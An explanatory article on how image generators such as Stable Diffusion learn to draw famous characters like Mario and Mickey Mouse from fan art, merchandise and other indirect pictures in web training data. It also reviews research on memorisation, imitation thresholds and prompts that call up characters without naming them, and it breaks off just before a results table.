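# How Generative Models Learn Famous Characters from Indirect Copies in Web Data

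## Captioned web pictures, characters and indirect exposure

Text-to-image generators, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E, are programs that turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Their developers train them on very large collections of captioned pictures, most of them from the web. The trained programs can draw many famous fictional characters, including Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader.

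They also draw such characters when the prompt names nobody. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, found that the prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produces Mario, the moustached hero of Nintendo's games. A generator that does this must have learned Mario's looks during training. It could have learned them from Nintendo's games, box covers and advertising, from the many pictures other people post online of fan art, Halloween costumes, birthday cakes and toys, or from both. The finished drawing is little help in telling which, since a competent Mario looks much the same whichever pictures the generator learned from.

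### From web page to generator

Image generators train on pictures paired with text. The public knows most about LAION-5B, a collection of about 5.85 billion such pairs that the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. Stable Diffusion trained on parts of it, and Midjourney also trained partly on it.

In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp reconstructed how LAION built its dataset. LAION's developers started with Common Crawl, another non-profit's monthly copy of billions of web pages. They collected images with "alt text", which screen readers speak aloud for visitors who cannot see the picture, and used that text as the caption. They then ran CLIP, a neural network from OpenAI that scores how well a text fits an image, and kept the pairs that scored above a threshold of 0.26 to 0.28, depending on the language. Nobody looked at the pictures, which would take one person 781 years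 of ordinary working hours at one second each. About 16% of the pairs lie within 0.01 of the threshold, so a slightly stricter setting would have removed some 937 million of them.

LAION distributes only the captions and web addresses of the pictures. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, other people used LAION's tools to make any version that includes the pictures themselves. A developer who wants to train on the collection has to download the pictures from those addresses, if they are still available.

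Buschek and Thorp point out that site owners often write alt text for search engines, such as "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear" for a picture of sunglasses. Many image-text pairs therefore come from sites whose users have reasons to write alt text, including nearly 155 million from the pinboard site Pinterest and 140 million from Shopify, which hosts online shops. This probably affects which pictures of characters have the character's name in their captions. Someone selling a Mario mug has good reason to type "Mario" into the alt text, while a photographer whose street scene includes a Mario poster has almost none.

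Turning the pairs into a generator means repeating one exercise a very large number of times. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Protection in Generative AI*, a technical survey, give the steps for diffusion models, the family to which Stable Diffusion belongs. Take a training picture x₀ and add random noise to it in many small steps:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

Here ε is a fresh sheet of random noise, and βₜ is a small number that sets how much of it step t adds. (The survey prints the last factor without its root; the root is what makes βₜ the variance of the added noise.) After enough steps nothing of the picture remains. A neural network f then receives a noisy version, the step number t and the caption c, and has to guess the noise. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to shrink the squared error

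‖ε − f(xₜ, t, c)‖²

averaged over pictures, steps and draws of noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and lets the network remove a little at a time, with the user's prompt in the place of c. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate decoder expands at the end. That saves computation and changes nothing in the logic.

The image network cannot use words directly, so a text encoder first turns the caption or prompt into numbers. In the original Stable Diffusion, this encoder is the text half of a CLIP network, which is larger than the CLIP network used to select LAION's English pairs and was trained separately. OpenAI trained it beforehand on its own image-text pairs, which it has not published. Outsiders can therefore inspect only one of the two bodies of training data behind Stable Diffusion. Even a complete inventory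 of LAION would not show what the encoder already associated with the word "Mario" before the image network was trained.

Later generators use other text encoders, and some no longer work by removing noise, but they still learn from pictures with text attached. The companies behind the strongest ones publish very little about which pictures they use, so most public knowledge of what training data contains concerns models of the Stable Diffusion generation.

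### Copying a picture and reproducing a character

For a given noisy picture and caption, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is an average of all the training pictures that could have produced the noisy picture, weighted by how likely each one is.

If a caption appears with only one photograph, and the data repeat that photograph hundreds of times, the average is that photograph, and prompting with the caption may reproduce it nearly unchanged. "Mario", by contrast, might appear with ten thousand different pictures. While the noise still hides almost everything, their average keeps what they share, a red cap above blue overalls, and blurs the poses and backgrounds, which vary. As the noise clears, the image settles into a particular pose and background, which need not come from any training picture.

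A network that computed the best guess exactly, on a finite set of pictures, would only ever return training pictures, because once the noise gets faint the weighted average becomes nearly identical to the nearest one. Real generators are much less exact. Stable Diffusion had roughly 890 million parameters and 2.3 billion training pictures, or less than half a parameter per picture. It is too small to store them all, and it presumably retains mostly what many pictures have in common.

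*Verbatim memorisation* is a model's ability to output a near-exact copy of one particular training image. *Character reproduction* is output in which a character is recognisable although the picture matches no single training image. The usual example of verbatim memorisation is a portrait photograph of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist, which Stable Diffusion can return grainier and slightly shifted but recognisable as the same photograph. Nicholas Carlini's team, which extracted it, generated 175 million pictures from the captions of 350,000 heavily repeated images and counted 109 near-copies. Characters are much easier to reproduce. When He and colleagues asked for 50 characters by name, a current model of the time produced about 30. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because Carlini's team wanted a match with a specific file and He's team only needed the character to be recognisable.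 The looser test suits characters better. As He and colleagues put it, a character behaves like a general concept that appears in many poses and sizes, and methods for detecting near-exact copies handle that badly.

The word "memorisation" on its own tends to blur the difference between storing a copy of a picture and being able to draw the character in it. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, complain that parties, courts and scholars in the copyright disputes over generative AI talk past one another because they disagree about what memorisation is. Showing that a generator has no copy of any Mario picture establishes that it hasn't memorised one verbatim, but not whether it can draw Mario.

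Some outputs are near-exact copies of only part of a training picture. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) describes how ordinary prompts such as "Abstract Art Unisex T-Shirt" can make Stable Diffusion 1.4 return recognisable people from listings on Redbubble and Zazzle, two sites that sell printed goods. Sellers on such sites paste thousands of different designs onto the same photograph of a person in a plain shirt, so the model can reproduce the photograph while varying the design. From a listing for a Mario T-shirt, the model can both memorise the photograph of the wearer and learn from another example of Mario, who appears elsewhere in many other forms.

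Matthew Sag, a legal scholar, gave the character case its best-known name, the "Snoopy problem". Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann summarise it in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*. Some characters are so common in training data that the model has a concept of them which anyone can easily call up, so typing "snoopy" into Midjourney or Stable Diffusion produces the cartoon beagle. Pictures of Snoopy on his doghouse, asleep or on a greeting card all show his ears, his nose and the black patch on his back, so these features recur in the training data even if no single picture does. The model can therefore learn the character without storing any picture of him. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann prefer the term "Snoopy effect", which leaves open whether it is a problem. James Grimmelmann and the journalist Timothy Lee have also called it the "Italian plumber problem".

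Lee and colleagues apply the term more broadly than is useful here, counting Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, which Midjourney replicates easily, as a case of the same effect. But every picture of *Starry Night* shows the same canvas, so a model that reproduces it may simply have memorised an image that appears many times in the data. Snoopy has no single original, since Charles Schulz alone drew nearly 18,000 *Peanuts* strips.

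Sag's Snoopy problem explains how a model can learn a character by averaging many pictures, without retaining any one of them. The explanation doesn't depend on who drew the pictures. The averaging works just as well whether all the Snoopies in the data are panels from Schulz's newspaper strip or none are.

### What counts as indirect

The *canonical source* of a character is the work in which the rights holder published it, such as a film, game or comic. A *derivative picture* is any other picture showing the character, such as fan art, a poster, a parody, or a picture of a costume or toy. *Indirect exposure* is training on derivative pictures of a character, whether or not the canonical source is also in the data. The term "derivative picture" is separate from copyright law's "derivative work", and a derivative picture may be licensed, lawful without a licence, or infringing.

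These definitions are harder to apply to a real dataset. In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Schultz searched LAION Face, a 40-million-image part of the LAION data, and found a drawing of Padmé Amidala, the queen from the *Star Wars* prequels. The artist, Jeff Lafferty, claims copyright in the drawing, which he based on a promotional still. Lucasfilm's costumed character had therefore been photographed for publicity and then drawn by Lafferty before LAION's software found the image.

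In cases like this, it helps to count the people or firms that made a copy or a new version between the canonical source and the file on the web, excluding the crawler. The table gives this count for seven awkward cases.

| Picture | What carries over | Immediate model | Hands | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film still on a fan wiki | One whole frame | The film | 1 (the fan who captured it) | Canonical source |
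| Buyer's photo of an official toy | Shape and colours, simplified for moulding | The toy | 2 (toy maker, buyer) | Derivative picture |
| Cosplayer (a fan dressed as the character) | Clothes, colours, emblem; rarely face or build | The film, or other fans' costumes | 2 or more (costume maker, photographer) | Derivative picture |
| Poster in the background of a street photo | The poster's artwork, small and at an angle | The poster | 2 (poster artist, photographer) | Derivative picture |
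| Parody | Enough traits for recognition; the rest deliberately wrong | The character as the parodist knows it | 1 | Derivative picture |
| AI-made picture that a crawler later collects | Whatever the earlier generator had learned | No single picture | No countable number | Derivative picture |
| Frame of *Steamboat Willie* (1928) | One whole frame | The film | 1 (whoever captured it) | Canonical source |

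Whether exposure is direct depends on the picture, not on the website that hosts it. Film stills are the case most likely to mislead. A fan wiki is unofficial, but a still posted there is a frame of the film, so a model that trains on it has had direct exposure. Conversely, a studio's own website may show a derivative picture, such as a photo of children in costume at a premiere.

The toy is official but not canonical. Nintendo licenses it and takes a share of the price, but the character first appeared in a game. The toy therefore counts as derivative here, as do studio posters and publicity stills. Measuring how much a generator learned from the rights holder's own material would require a separate class for licensed goods and advertising, between the canonical source and fan work. Some characters also began as merchandise. Hello Kitty first appeared on a coin purse, so a snapshot of that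 purse shows the canonical source.

Cosplay photos are usually captioned with the character's name, because cosplayers want to be recognised. Training on these photos links the name to the costume, but also to a human face and a convention hall. A Spider-Man costume loses little of the character's appearance, because the mask covers the wearer's face. A Mickey Mouse costume loses nearly everything about the head, unless the fan wears a full character head. How useful a derivative picture is for training therefore depends at least as much on the character as on the skill of whoever made the picture.

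The poster in the street is the opposite case, where the likeness may be excellent but the caption is about the street. The picture counts under the definition because it shows the character, but it does little to help the network connect the character's look with its name. Courts sometimes disregard such details. Lee and colleagues cite a US case in which the court held that a film scene did not infringe the copyrighted artwork on a pinball machine in the background. The definition of a derivative picture has no minimum size for the character, so a researcher counting such pictures will have to set one.

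A single parody is a poor example to learn a character from because it changes traits on purpose. It still has to keep enough of the character for people to get the joke, and the traits it keeps are likely to be the ones that all the other pictures share. In the averaging process described above, the distortions in many different parodies would tend to cancel out. The exception is a joke so popular that thousands of people repeat the same distortion, which then becomes a shared trait.

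Counting the hands a picture has passed through does not work for AI-made pictures. If one generator draws Mario and a crawler collects the result to train another, the second is indirectly exposed to Mario even if the first trained only on Nintendo's screenshots. AI-made pictures influenced training early on. LAION published a subset of its data with "high visual quality", which was used in the last rounds of Stable Diffusion's training. Buschek and Thorp report that the model that picked this subset had trained partly on ratings of 238,000 AI-made images. Those images helped decide which pictures got the extra rounds, though Stable Diffusion did not train on them.

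The United States copyright in *Steamboat Willie* ended on 1 January 2024, but a frame of the film is still a canonical source for Mickey Mouse, because Disney presented the character in it. Early in 2024 Pierre-Carl Langlais, a French AI researcher, fine-tuned a version of Stable Diffusion XL on 96 stills from three Disney shorts of 1928. Cartoon Brew, an animation news site, reported that the model's pictures frequently included features that do not come from the shorts, and attributed this to what Stable Diffusion had already learned. Its earlier training data contained billions of other pictures, including later Mickeys by Disney and presumably many by other people. A character with a long career has several canonical sources, and derivative pictures may follow any of them. A modern fan drawing of Mickey with white gloves and red shorts, for example, is based partly on films later than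 *Steamboat Willie*.

Another of Schultz's finds shows that the number of hands a picture has passed through doesn't determine how closely it resembles the original. Walker Evans photographed Allie Mae Burroughs in 1936. In 1981 the artist Sherrie Levine photographed Evans's picture, and Michael Mandiberg later scanned Levine's. Mandiberg's scan has passed through two people's hands since Evans and looks almost exactly like the original, while a parody that has passed through only one may look like nothing the studio ever released. The number of hands describes how a picture reached the web, so likeness has to be judged separately, by looking at the picture.

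### Sufficient, or the main route

Two claims about indirect exposure are easily confused. The first is that it is *sufficient*, meaning that a model can learn to reproduce a character from derivative pictures alone. The second is that it is the *main route*, meaning that large web-trained generators learned characters such as Mario and Mickey mainly from derivative pictures, although their training data also included canonical ones.

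A single well-documented model can show that indirect copies are enough to learn a character, at least for the characters it draws. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) shows Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader generated by CommonCanvas-XL-C, whose training data consisted of Creative Commons photographs. Stable Diffusion did not necessarily learn them in the same way. A model might learn Darth Vader from snapshots of costumes when it has nothing else, but still learn him mostly from film stills when it has both.

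The intellectual property scholar Andres Guadamuz clearly stated the claim that indirect copies are the main route on his blog TechnoLlama in August 2024. He expected that if Nintendo sued and the parties traced the training pictures, most would come from sites such as Pinterest, Etsy, DeviantArt and Reddit, because an image search for Mario and Luigi returns thousands of sites, some official but most with users sharing things. That is a sensible guess about the web, but he did not check it against a training set.

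The closest thing to a check on Guadamuz's expectation is Willison (2022), *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*, which describes a searchable database of 12,096,835 LAION pairs that Willison built with the writer Andy Baio. The five hosts with the most images were Pinterest (1,043,949), Fine Art America, which sells prints and posters (601,106), the stock photo site 123RF (497,244), Shopify (241,632) and the photo host SmugMug (225,582). Redbubble had about 90,000 images, DeviantArt 67,000 and Etsy 47,000. None of these hosts is a film studio or a games company, which fits Guadamuz's expectation.

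The site hosting a picture is weak evidence of what the picture shows. Pinterest users, for example, can pin film frames or photos of cakes. Baio found 6,292 images on the domain of ArtStation, a portfolio site for artists, and another 2,740 that had "artstation" in the caption but were hosted elsewhere, including on Pinterest. He and Willison also searched the captions for character names and found 4,993 images for Captain Marvel, 2,950 for Batman and 520 for Mickey Mouse. A search for "Mario" also returns other Marios, misses pictures whose captions leave out the name, and doesn't distinguish a comic panel from a lunchbox with the character on it.

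The sample is also small and far from random. It amounts to 2% of the 600 million images used to train the last versions of Stable Diffusion and 0.5% of the 2.3 billion used in the first stage (Baio, 2022, *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images...*). It includes only the pictures that scored highest for visual appeal. This may favour posters and polished fan art over blurry photos of toys, but nobody has tested this.

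No published study appears to have sampled one character's pictures from a web-scale dataset and sorted them into canonical and derivative. The work would be tedious but feasible. Access to the data got worse in December 2023, when Stanford researchers reported more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B and LAION withdrew the dataset. Willison's search tool went offline the same month. Outsiders have no dataset to sample for the commercial generators that most people use.

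Even a careful count would answer only part of the question, because "main route" can mean either that most pictures of a character are derivative or that the derivative pictures had the most influence on what the model learned. The second meaning concerns *counterfactual influence*, which is how an output would have changed had certain images been left out of training. A group's influence can be larger or smaller than its share of the pictures. Game screenshots of Mario are very consistent, so a few hundred might fix his looks more firmly than several thousand fan drawings in which the shape of his nose varies. Or the drawings and costumes might matter more than their number suggests, because they show him in places where no game has put him. Finding out would require retraining a model without one group of pictures, or estimating what such a run would produce.

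## How many pictures a model needs to see

Working out how many pictures of something a model needs is hard for the same reason as working out which pictures taught it: the clean experiment means training the model again. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, proposed a way round this. They wanted to estimate the *imitation threshold*, the smallest number of training images of something from which a model can recognisably reproduce it. For a concept Z, such as one person's face or one painter's style, they define it as

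min { k : I(M_k(p)) = 1 }

M_k is a model whose training data contain exactly k images of Z, and p is a prompt that mentions Z. I is 1 if Z is recognisable in the pictures M_k generates from p, and 0 otherwise. The formula does not specify which k images, so it has a single answer only if every set of k images of Z would give the same result. That is doubtful for characters, because their pictures range from film frames to snapshots of birthday cakes.

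To measure the threshold for a concept directly, a researcher would train models on different numbers of images until one could draw the concept and a model with one image fewer could not. If each new model halves the remaining range, a concept with 100,000 images requires training about 16 models. Verma and colleagues estimate that training Stable Diffusion once costs $600,000, so measuring the threshold for a single face or style would cost about $10 million.

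### One model, many faces

The researchers instead used an existing model. Its training data contain a handful of photographs of some celebrities and many thousands of photographs of others, so they compared people with different numbers of photographs instead of varying the number for one person. They assembled four sets of 400 concepts each (celebrities, politicians, classical painters and modern painters) and estimated one threshold per set. The celebrity threshold applies to celebrities' faces in general, not to any particular celebrity.

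To count the pictures of a concept, the researchers first search the LAION captions for its name, then use a recognition network to compare up to 100,000 of the matching images with a few reference pictures. This comparison is needed because only about 60% of the images whose captions mention a concept actually show it. The celebrities' counts range from zero to 362,388 (Donald Trump). Most are probably too low, because the researchers could download only 74% of the candidate images and, for anyone with fewer than 100,000 candidates, counted only the images they had downloaded. If the dead links still worked when Stable Diffusion's developers collected the pictures, the true counts and the thresholds would both be about a third higher.

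Next, the model generates 1,000 pictures of each concept, 200 from each of five prompts such as "Close-up headshot of X". Another network turns every face into a list of numbers, and the likeness score is the similarity between the lists for the generated faces and those for the ten training photographs that resemble them most. The score uses only ten because Samuel L. Jackson's training photographs, for instance, show him at many ages, with and without hair and beard, while Stable Diffusion draws him only as bald and middle-aged. Comparing with all his photographs would lower the score for looks the model doesn't need to reproduce. The method for painters is the same, but with a network that compares styles.

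Finally, the researchers sort the 400 concepts by image count and use a change-detection algorithm to find where the average likeness score shifts. They take the first shift as the threshold.

To check the scores against human judgment, the researchers asked 15 people to rate 100 generated portraits of 40 celebrities for likeness, from 1 to 5. Ranking the portraits by rating and by score gave similar orders (a correlation of 0.85, where 1 means identical). When the researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as a success, people's verdicts agreed with the threshold 82.5% of the time. For styles, one art expert rated pictures in the manner of 20 painters, with a correlation of 0.91 and 95% agreement. These checks support the score better than they support the exact threshold. The researchers picked half the celebrities at random from below the threshold and half from above, so most had image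 counts far from it, and a threshold a hundred images higher or lower might have agreed with people about as well.

### The estimates and their revision

The journal version, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025), raised all the estimates and added an older model. In the table, the number before each arrow is from 2024 and the number after it is from December 2025.

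| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical styles | Modern styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 364 → 399 | 234 → 284 | 112 → 304 | 198 → 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 364 → 371 | 234 → 302 | 112 → 302 | 198 → 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 → 617 | 369 → 385 | 185 → 330 | 241 → 292 |
| Latent diffusion model (2025 only) | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |

Most of the change probably comes from the statistics. In 2024 the team ran the change-detection algorithm once on each full set, while in 2025 they ran it on 1,000 random subsets and averaged the results. For classical painters in Stable Diffusion 1.1, the 2024 run found two shifts, at 112 and 391 images, and the team reported the first. In subsets where the early shift doesn't show, the algorithm would return the later one, which would pull the average up to a value in between, such as 304.

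The 2025 version gives the celebrity threshold for Stable Diffusion 1.1 as 399 ± 3 images in the results table and 399 ± 85 in the text. Dividing 85 by the square root of 1,000, the number of repetitions, gives about 3, and the other three pairs of margins for this model fit the same pattern. The larger margin therefore appears to be the spread between subsets, and the smaller one the uncertainty in the average. A threshold somewhere between 300 and 500 images is a fair reading of the evidence for celebrities in this model. The 2024 version concluded that models cannot imitate concepts with fewer than 200 images, although its own estimates for classical painters were 112 and 185.

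The threshold depends on both the model and the subject. Versions 1.1 to 1.5 of Stable Diffusion have nearly the same threshold for politicians, and version 2.1 has a higher one. Verma and colleagues attribute the difference to the text encoder, since the 1.x versions use OpenAI's CLIP and 2.1 uses OpenCLIP, an open counterpart. This is plausible but hard to establish from these models, because 2.1 was also trained on different data. If they are right, part of the 1.x models' ability to draw famous people comes from the unpublished pictures OpenAI used to train CLIP, which a count of LAION images leaves out.

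### Names that hide pictures, and pictures that teach little

Some concepts don't fit the pattern. The actress Thandiwe Newton had 172 images, well below the threshold, but scored 0.26, while people with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. She was credited as Thandie Newton for most of her career, and the researchers found another 12,177 images under that spelling. The text encoder represents the two spellings almost identically (a similarity of 0.96), so the model also learns what "Thandiwe Newton" looks like from pictures captioned "Thandie Newton". The researchers found that most celebrities with low counts and high scores had such aliases. Characters often have several names too. Spider-Man is also called Spiderman, Peter Parker and Spidey, so a search for one name would miss much of the data.

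For other people, the model produced poor likenesses despite having many training images. Cacee Cobb appeared in 706 images but was alone in only 6, and Sofia Hellqvist was alone in 67 of 1,296. When a caption names one person and the photograph shows five, the example doesn't show which face the name belongs to. Group photographs explained about a fifth of these cases, and the researchers found no common cause for the rest. The same effect may be why politicians have lower thresholds than celebrities, since among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians had about twice as many solo pictures.

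The method also assumes that a picture shows a concept only if the caption mentions it. Verma and colleagues tested this by looking for the ten most popular celebrities in 100,000 random LAION images. They found Abraham Lincoln's face 52 times, but only one of those captions named him. They considered the assumption reasonable because the 51 missed images were just 0.051% of the sample. The 2024 version scales this up to the full dataset, which gives 1.17 million missed pictures of Lincoln, against the 70,722 that the method counted. Some of these may be false matches, and pictures without his name in the caption can't do much to teach a model the name. Even so, a caption search may miss most pictures of a very famous face. It would probably miss even more pictures of characters, because they appear on lunchboxes, in bedrooms and on shopfronts that people photograph for other reasons.

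### Does every picture count the same?

The method rests on three assumptions, and the team reports that all three hold. The tests are weaker than that suggests.

The first assumption is that concepts within a set are interchangeable, so that the result for a celebrity with 400 images shows what the result for another celebrity would have been with 400. To test this, the researchers paired concepts whose image counts differed by fewer than 10 and averaged the differences in their scores. The averages were between −0.009 and 0.002. But some are negative, so positive and negative differences must have cancelled out, and we would expect an average near zero even if the two concepts in a typical pair had very different scores.

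The second assumption is that nothing else, such as fame outside the dataset, drives both the count and the likeness. The team tested this by continuing to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 on photographs of ten politicians, including Javier Milei, who became prominent after its release. They used between 50 and 800 photographs of each, mixed with enough random LAION images to make 10,000. The average likeness reached the level of politicians above the threshold at about 250 images, close to the 234 that the comparison method gave for that model in 2024. This is the best evidence that the thresholds are roughly right. However, the politician's images were far more concentrated than in the original training. At 250 images, one training image in 40 showed the politician, while 234 images in 2.3 billion is about one in ten million.

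The third assumption is that every image of a concept contributes equally, and it matters most for indirect exposure. Verma and colleagues questioned it in the 2024 version, noting that people with mostly close-up, solo photographs scored higher than people in crowded ones. In the 2025 version, they tested it on five of the politicians by drawing 400 photographs at random from a pool, continuing the training on them, and repeating this 20 times. The scores barely moved, with a standard deviation of 0.02 or 0.03 around averages of 0.30 to 0.38. But any random 400 photographs from the same pool will contain about the same mix of close-ups and crowd shots, so the result doesn't show that individual images contribute equally. A proper test would compare training on 400 portraits with training on 400 group photographs, and the case of Cacee Cobb suggests what the result would be.

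Suppose instead that each picture i has a weight wᵢ, which is how much the model learns from it compared with a clean, correctly captioned picture of the character alone. The model can then draw the character once the sum of the weights passes the threshold. If the threshold were 250 and the model learned a fifth as much from a photograph of a toy as from a clean film still, 1,250 toy photographs would have the same effect as 250 stills.

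It is unclear whether a toy photograph contributes less than a film still, because nobody appears to have measured how much each kind of picture contributes to learning a character. The toy's proportions are slightly wrong, and its plastic has seams and shine that the character lacks. But a shop listing typically shows one toy in the middle of the frame with the character's name in the caption, the arrangement that worked best for politicians. A still from an ensemble film may show six characters in the dark under a caption that gives only the film's title. The film still shows the character more accurately but may do less to link the name to the character's appearance. A still of the character alone, with its name in the caption, is probably better than either.

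### From faces and styles to characters

Neither version of the study tested fictional characters, but many of them may well have lower thresholds. Snoopy has a few recurring features, so pictures of him look far more alike than photographs of an actor do. An imperfect picture of a character is also easier to recognise. A real person's face is recognisable only if its fine proportions are right, while a red cap, a moustache and blue overalls are enough for Mario even if the nose is wrong.

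Other factors could raise the threshold. Derivative pictures vary in ways that photographs of one person don't, since they include plush toys, pixel art and people in costume. Some characters have been redesigned every few years, and some have names, such as Link or Flash, that usually mean something else in captions. On balance, characters with a simple, constant design probably need fewer images than a celebrity, and live-action characters who depend on one actor's face probably need about as many.

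The strictness of the likeness test also makes a large difference. *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Moayeri et al., 2025) used a different measure of style copying and found that 20% of 372 prolific artists appeared to be at risk from simple prompts. A threshold of a few hundred pictures, like Verma and colleagues', would put a much larger share at risk, since most prolific artists presumably have more pictures than that online.

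For the most famous characters, the exact threshold hardly matters. Willison and Baio's sample contains 520 Mickey Mouse captions, which scales up to roughly 100,000 pictures in the full 2.3 billion pairs. If only one in a hundred of those were Disney frames, there would still be 1,000 frames, more than any threshold in the table, and the same is true of fan pictures. Either kind alone could probably have taught the model Mickey, so the threshold can't be used to tell which kind did. The distinction matters more for minor characters with a few hundred pictures in all, where fan art or merchandise might determine whether a model can draw the character.

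### Frequency and ability

In the experiment with the ten politicians, the average likeness rose gradually, with no obvious step around 250 images. It was 0.07 after 50 images, 0.16 after 100, 0.21 after 200, 0.29 after 400 and 0.34 after 800, so each doubling added between 0.05 and 0.09. The word "threshold" suggests a sudden jump partly because the method uses a change-detection algorithm, which looks for one.

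An earlier paper, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern in image recognition. Models needed exponentially more training images of a concept for each equal gain in accuracy at classifying it. Accuracy grows roughly as a + b·log(n), where n is the number of images, so going from 100 to 1,000 images helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On such a curve, a threshold is the number of images at which the likeness passes whatever level someone has chosen to call recognisable.

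Later work looks at combinations. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) separates how often two words appear together from how often each appears at all, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

The co-occurrence score for two words is positive when captions contain both more often than chance would predict. Scoring "Mario" with "kart" and with "costume" could help show which words tend to appear with the character's name in the data. However, the study covers only words that occur more than 10,000 times in a LAION dataset of 400 million image-text pairs, so it would exclude most minor characters.

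*RADIANCE* (2026) describes how a frequent concept in a prompt can suppress a much rarer attribute, even in a model that can draw that attribute. For example, a request for a dolphin with thorns tends to produce an ordinary dolphin. By the same logic, a model trained on a great many standard pictures of Mario would tend to ignore a request to change his clothes. Cosplay and fan art, which show characters in unusual outfits and places, might weaken that tendency.

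The training method also affects how well a model learns from a given number of pictures. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) reports an experiment that continued a model's training on images of ten common and rare concepts, using the same pictures with each method. With ordinary training, the model succeeded on 33.3% of the test prompts. Weighting the training error by each concept's rarity raised this to 49.3%, and the study's own weighting method raised it to 65.7%.

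Developers of recent generators change how many pictures of each subject a model sees. *LongCat-Next* (2026) argues that models trained on raw web data spend much of their capacity on repetitive subjects such as generic portraits, and describes a rebalanced set of about 300 million pairs. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes training small add-on models on a few examples of a rare concept or style, using them to generate more, and mixing a small share of the results into the main training. If one of those rare concepts were a character, the main model would learn it partly from AI-generated derivative pictures.

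*WeLM-Image* (2026) sets a quota of images for each concept in a large vocabulary and fills it with unique pictures, instead of sampling in proportion to how common each concept is on the web. If the vocabulary includes characters, such a quota gives obscure ones more pictures and famous ones fewer than a raw crawl would. The number of pictures of Mario on the web is then a poor guide to the number in training. The rule for choosing which pictures fill the quota could also shift the balance between canonical and derivative ones, even unintentionally.

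## How names and generic words come to produce a character

A network could learn what Mario looks like from several hundred pictures and still be unable to draw him on request, because requests are made in words. It learns to connect words with images from captions, which are its best clue to what a picture shows when noise covers nearly all of it.

Almost every picture captioned "Pikachu" shows the same yellow creature, so the name is a very strong clue to the character. Ordinary words can work nearly as well in combination. "Plumber" alone mostly accompanies photographs of people mending sinks, and "videogame" accompanies thousands of different games. Captions with both words are far rarer, and presumably most of them belong to pictures of Mario. The network therefore associates the combination with Mario, though neither word is his name. This association can form even if few captions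 for pictures of Mario mention plumbing, as long as even fewer captions for other games do.

Words act on the picture through a mechanism called cross-attention. At every step of removing noise, the network computes a weight for each image region i and each prompt word j:

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here qᵢ is a list of d numbers that the network derives from the region, kⱼ is a list of the same length that it derives from the text encoder's output for the word, and the sum runs over all the words in the prompt. A region with a large weight for one word takes most of its guidance from that word. Zhang, Teoh and colleagues (2023), in *On Copyright Risks of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, plotted these weights for Stable Diffusion 2 and the prompt "the legend of zelda", and found that the weights for "zelda" were concentrated on the character in the picture. (The hero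 of those games is actually called Link. Captions that give only the title over pictures of him would tie Zelda's name to his looks.)

They then built sentences on unrelated subjects around such heavily weighted words. Given one that begins "Monster energy and power emanate from the depths of a dormant volcano", Stable Diffusion produced the branding of the drink Monster Energy. A reader would picture a volcano, but the model had learned what pictures captioned "monster energy" look like.

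The link between generic words and a character may also come from the text encoder, which may have learned from its training captions to represent "Mario" and "plumber" as similar.

### Indirect anchoring and indirect exposure

He and colleagues use the term *indirect anchoring* for producing a character with a prompt that does not contain its name. This differs from indirect exposure, which concerns the data the developer trained on, and either can occur without the other.

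CommonCanvas-XL-C, which was trained only on Creative Commons photographs with machine-written captions, is a case of exposure without anchoring. When Alkhatib and colleagues entered the prompt "SpongeBob SquarePants", the model produced SpongeBob, although any pictures of him in the training data were presumably people's own photographs of things like toys and balloons.

Conversely, a generator trained only on Nintendo's own screenshots, with captions such as "videogame plumber jumps over a barrel", would produce Mario when prompted with "videogame, plumber", even though it had never seen a fan drawing or toy. Nobody seems to have trained such a model, but a famous artwork provides a similar example. Zhang and colleagues found that prompts containing "great wave" consistently produced pictures resembling Hokusai's print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*. Most web pictures with those words presumably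 reproduce the print itself, so the model didn't need imitations to learn the link. The example is imperfect because "great wave" is also part of the print's title.

It follows that a Mario who appears unasked tells us nothing about whether the model learned him from Nintendo or from fans.

### Fifty characters, with and without their names

He and colleagues measured how often a model draws a character when prompted with its name and how often when prompted with other words. They chose 50 popular characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Monkey D. Luffy, the pirate hero of the manga *One Piece*. Most of the tests used Playground v2.5, an open image generator. They asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, whether each picture contained a copyrighted character and which one.

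To check this detector, six of the researchers independently labelled 200 generated pictures, and GPT-4V agreed with the majority on 82.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was 0.65. Putting the character's name in the question lowered accuracy to 69%, presumably because the question then suggested the answer. An error rate of about one in six is large compared with some of the differences between prompts. False alarms seem rare on pictures that don't resemble any particular character, since the detector found fewer than 2 characters in 50 pictures in one later test, so most of the doubtful cases are probably lookalikes.

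The table gives the number of characters detected out of 50 for several kinds of prompt. The numbers are averages over repeated runs, except in the last two rows.

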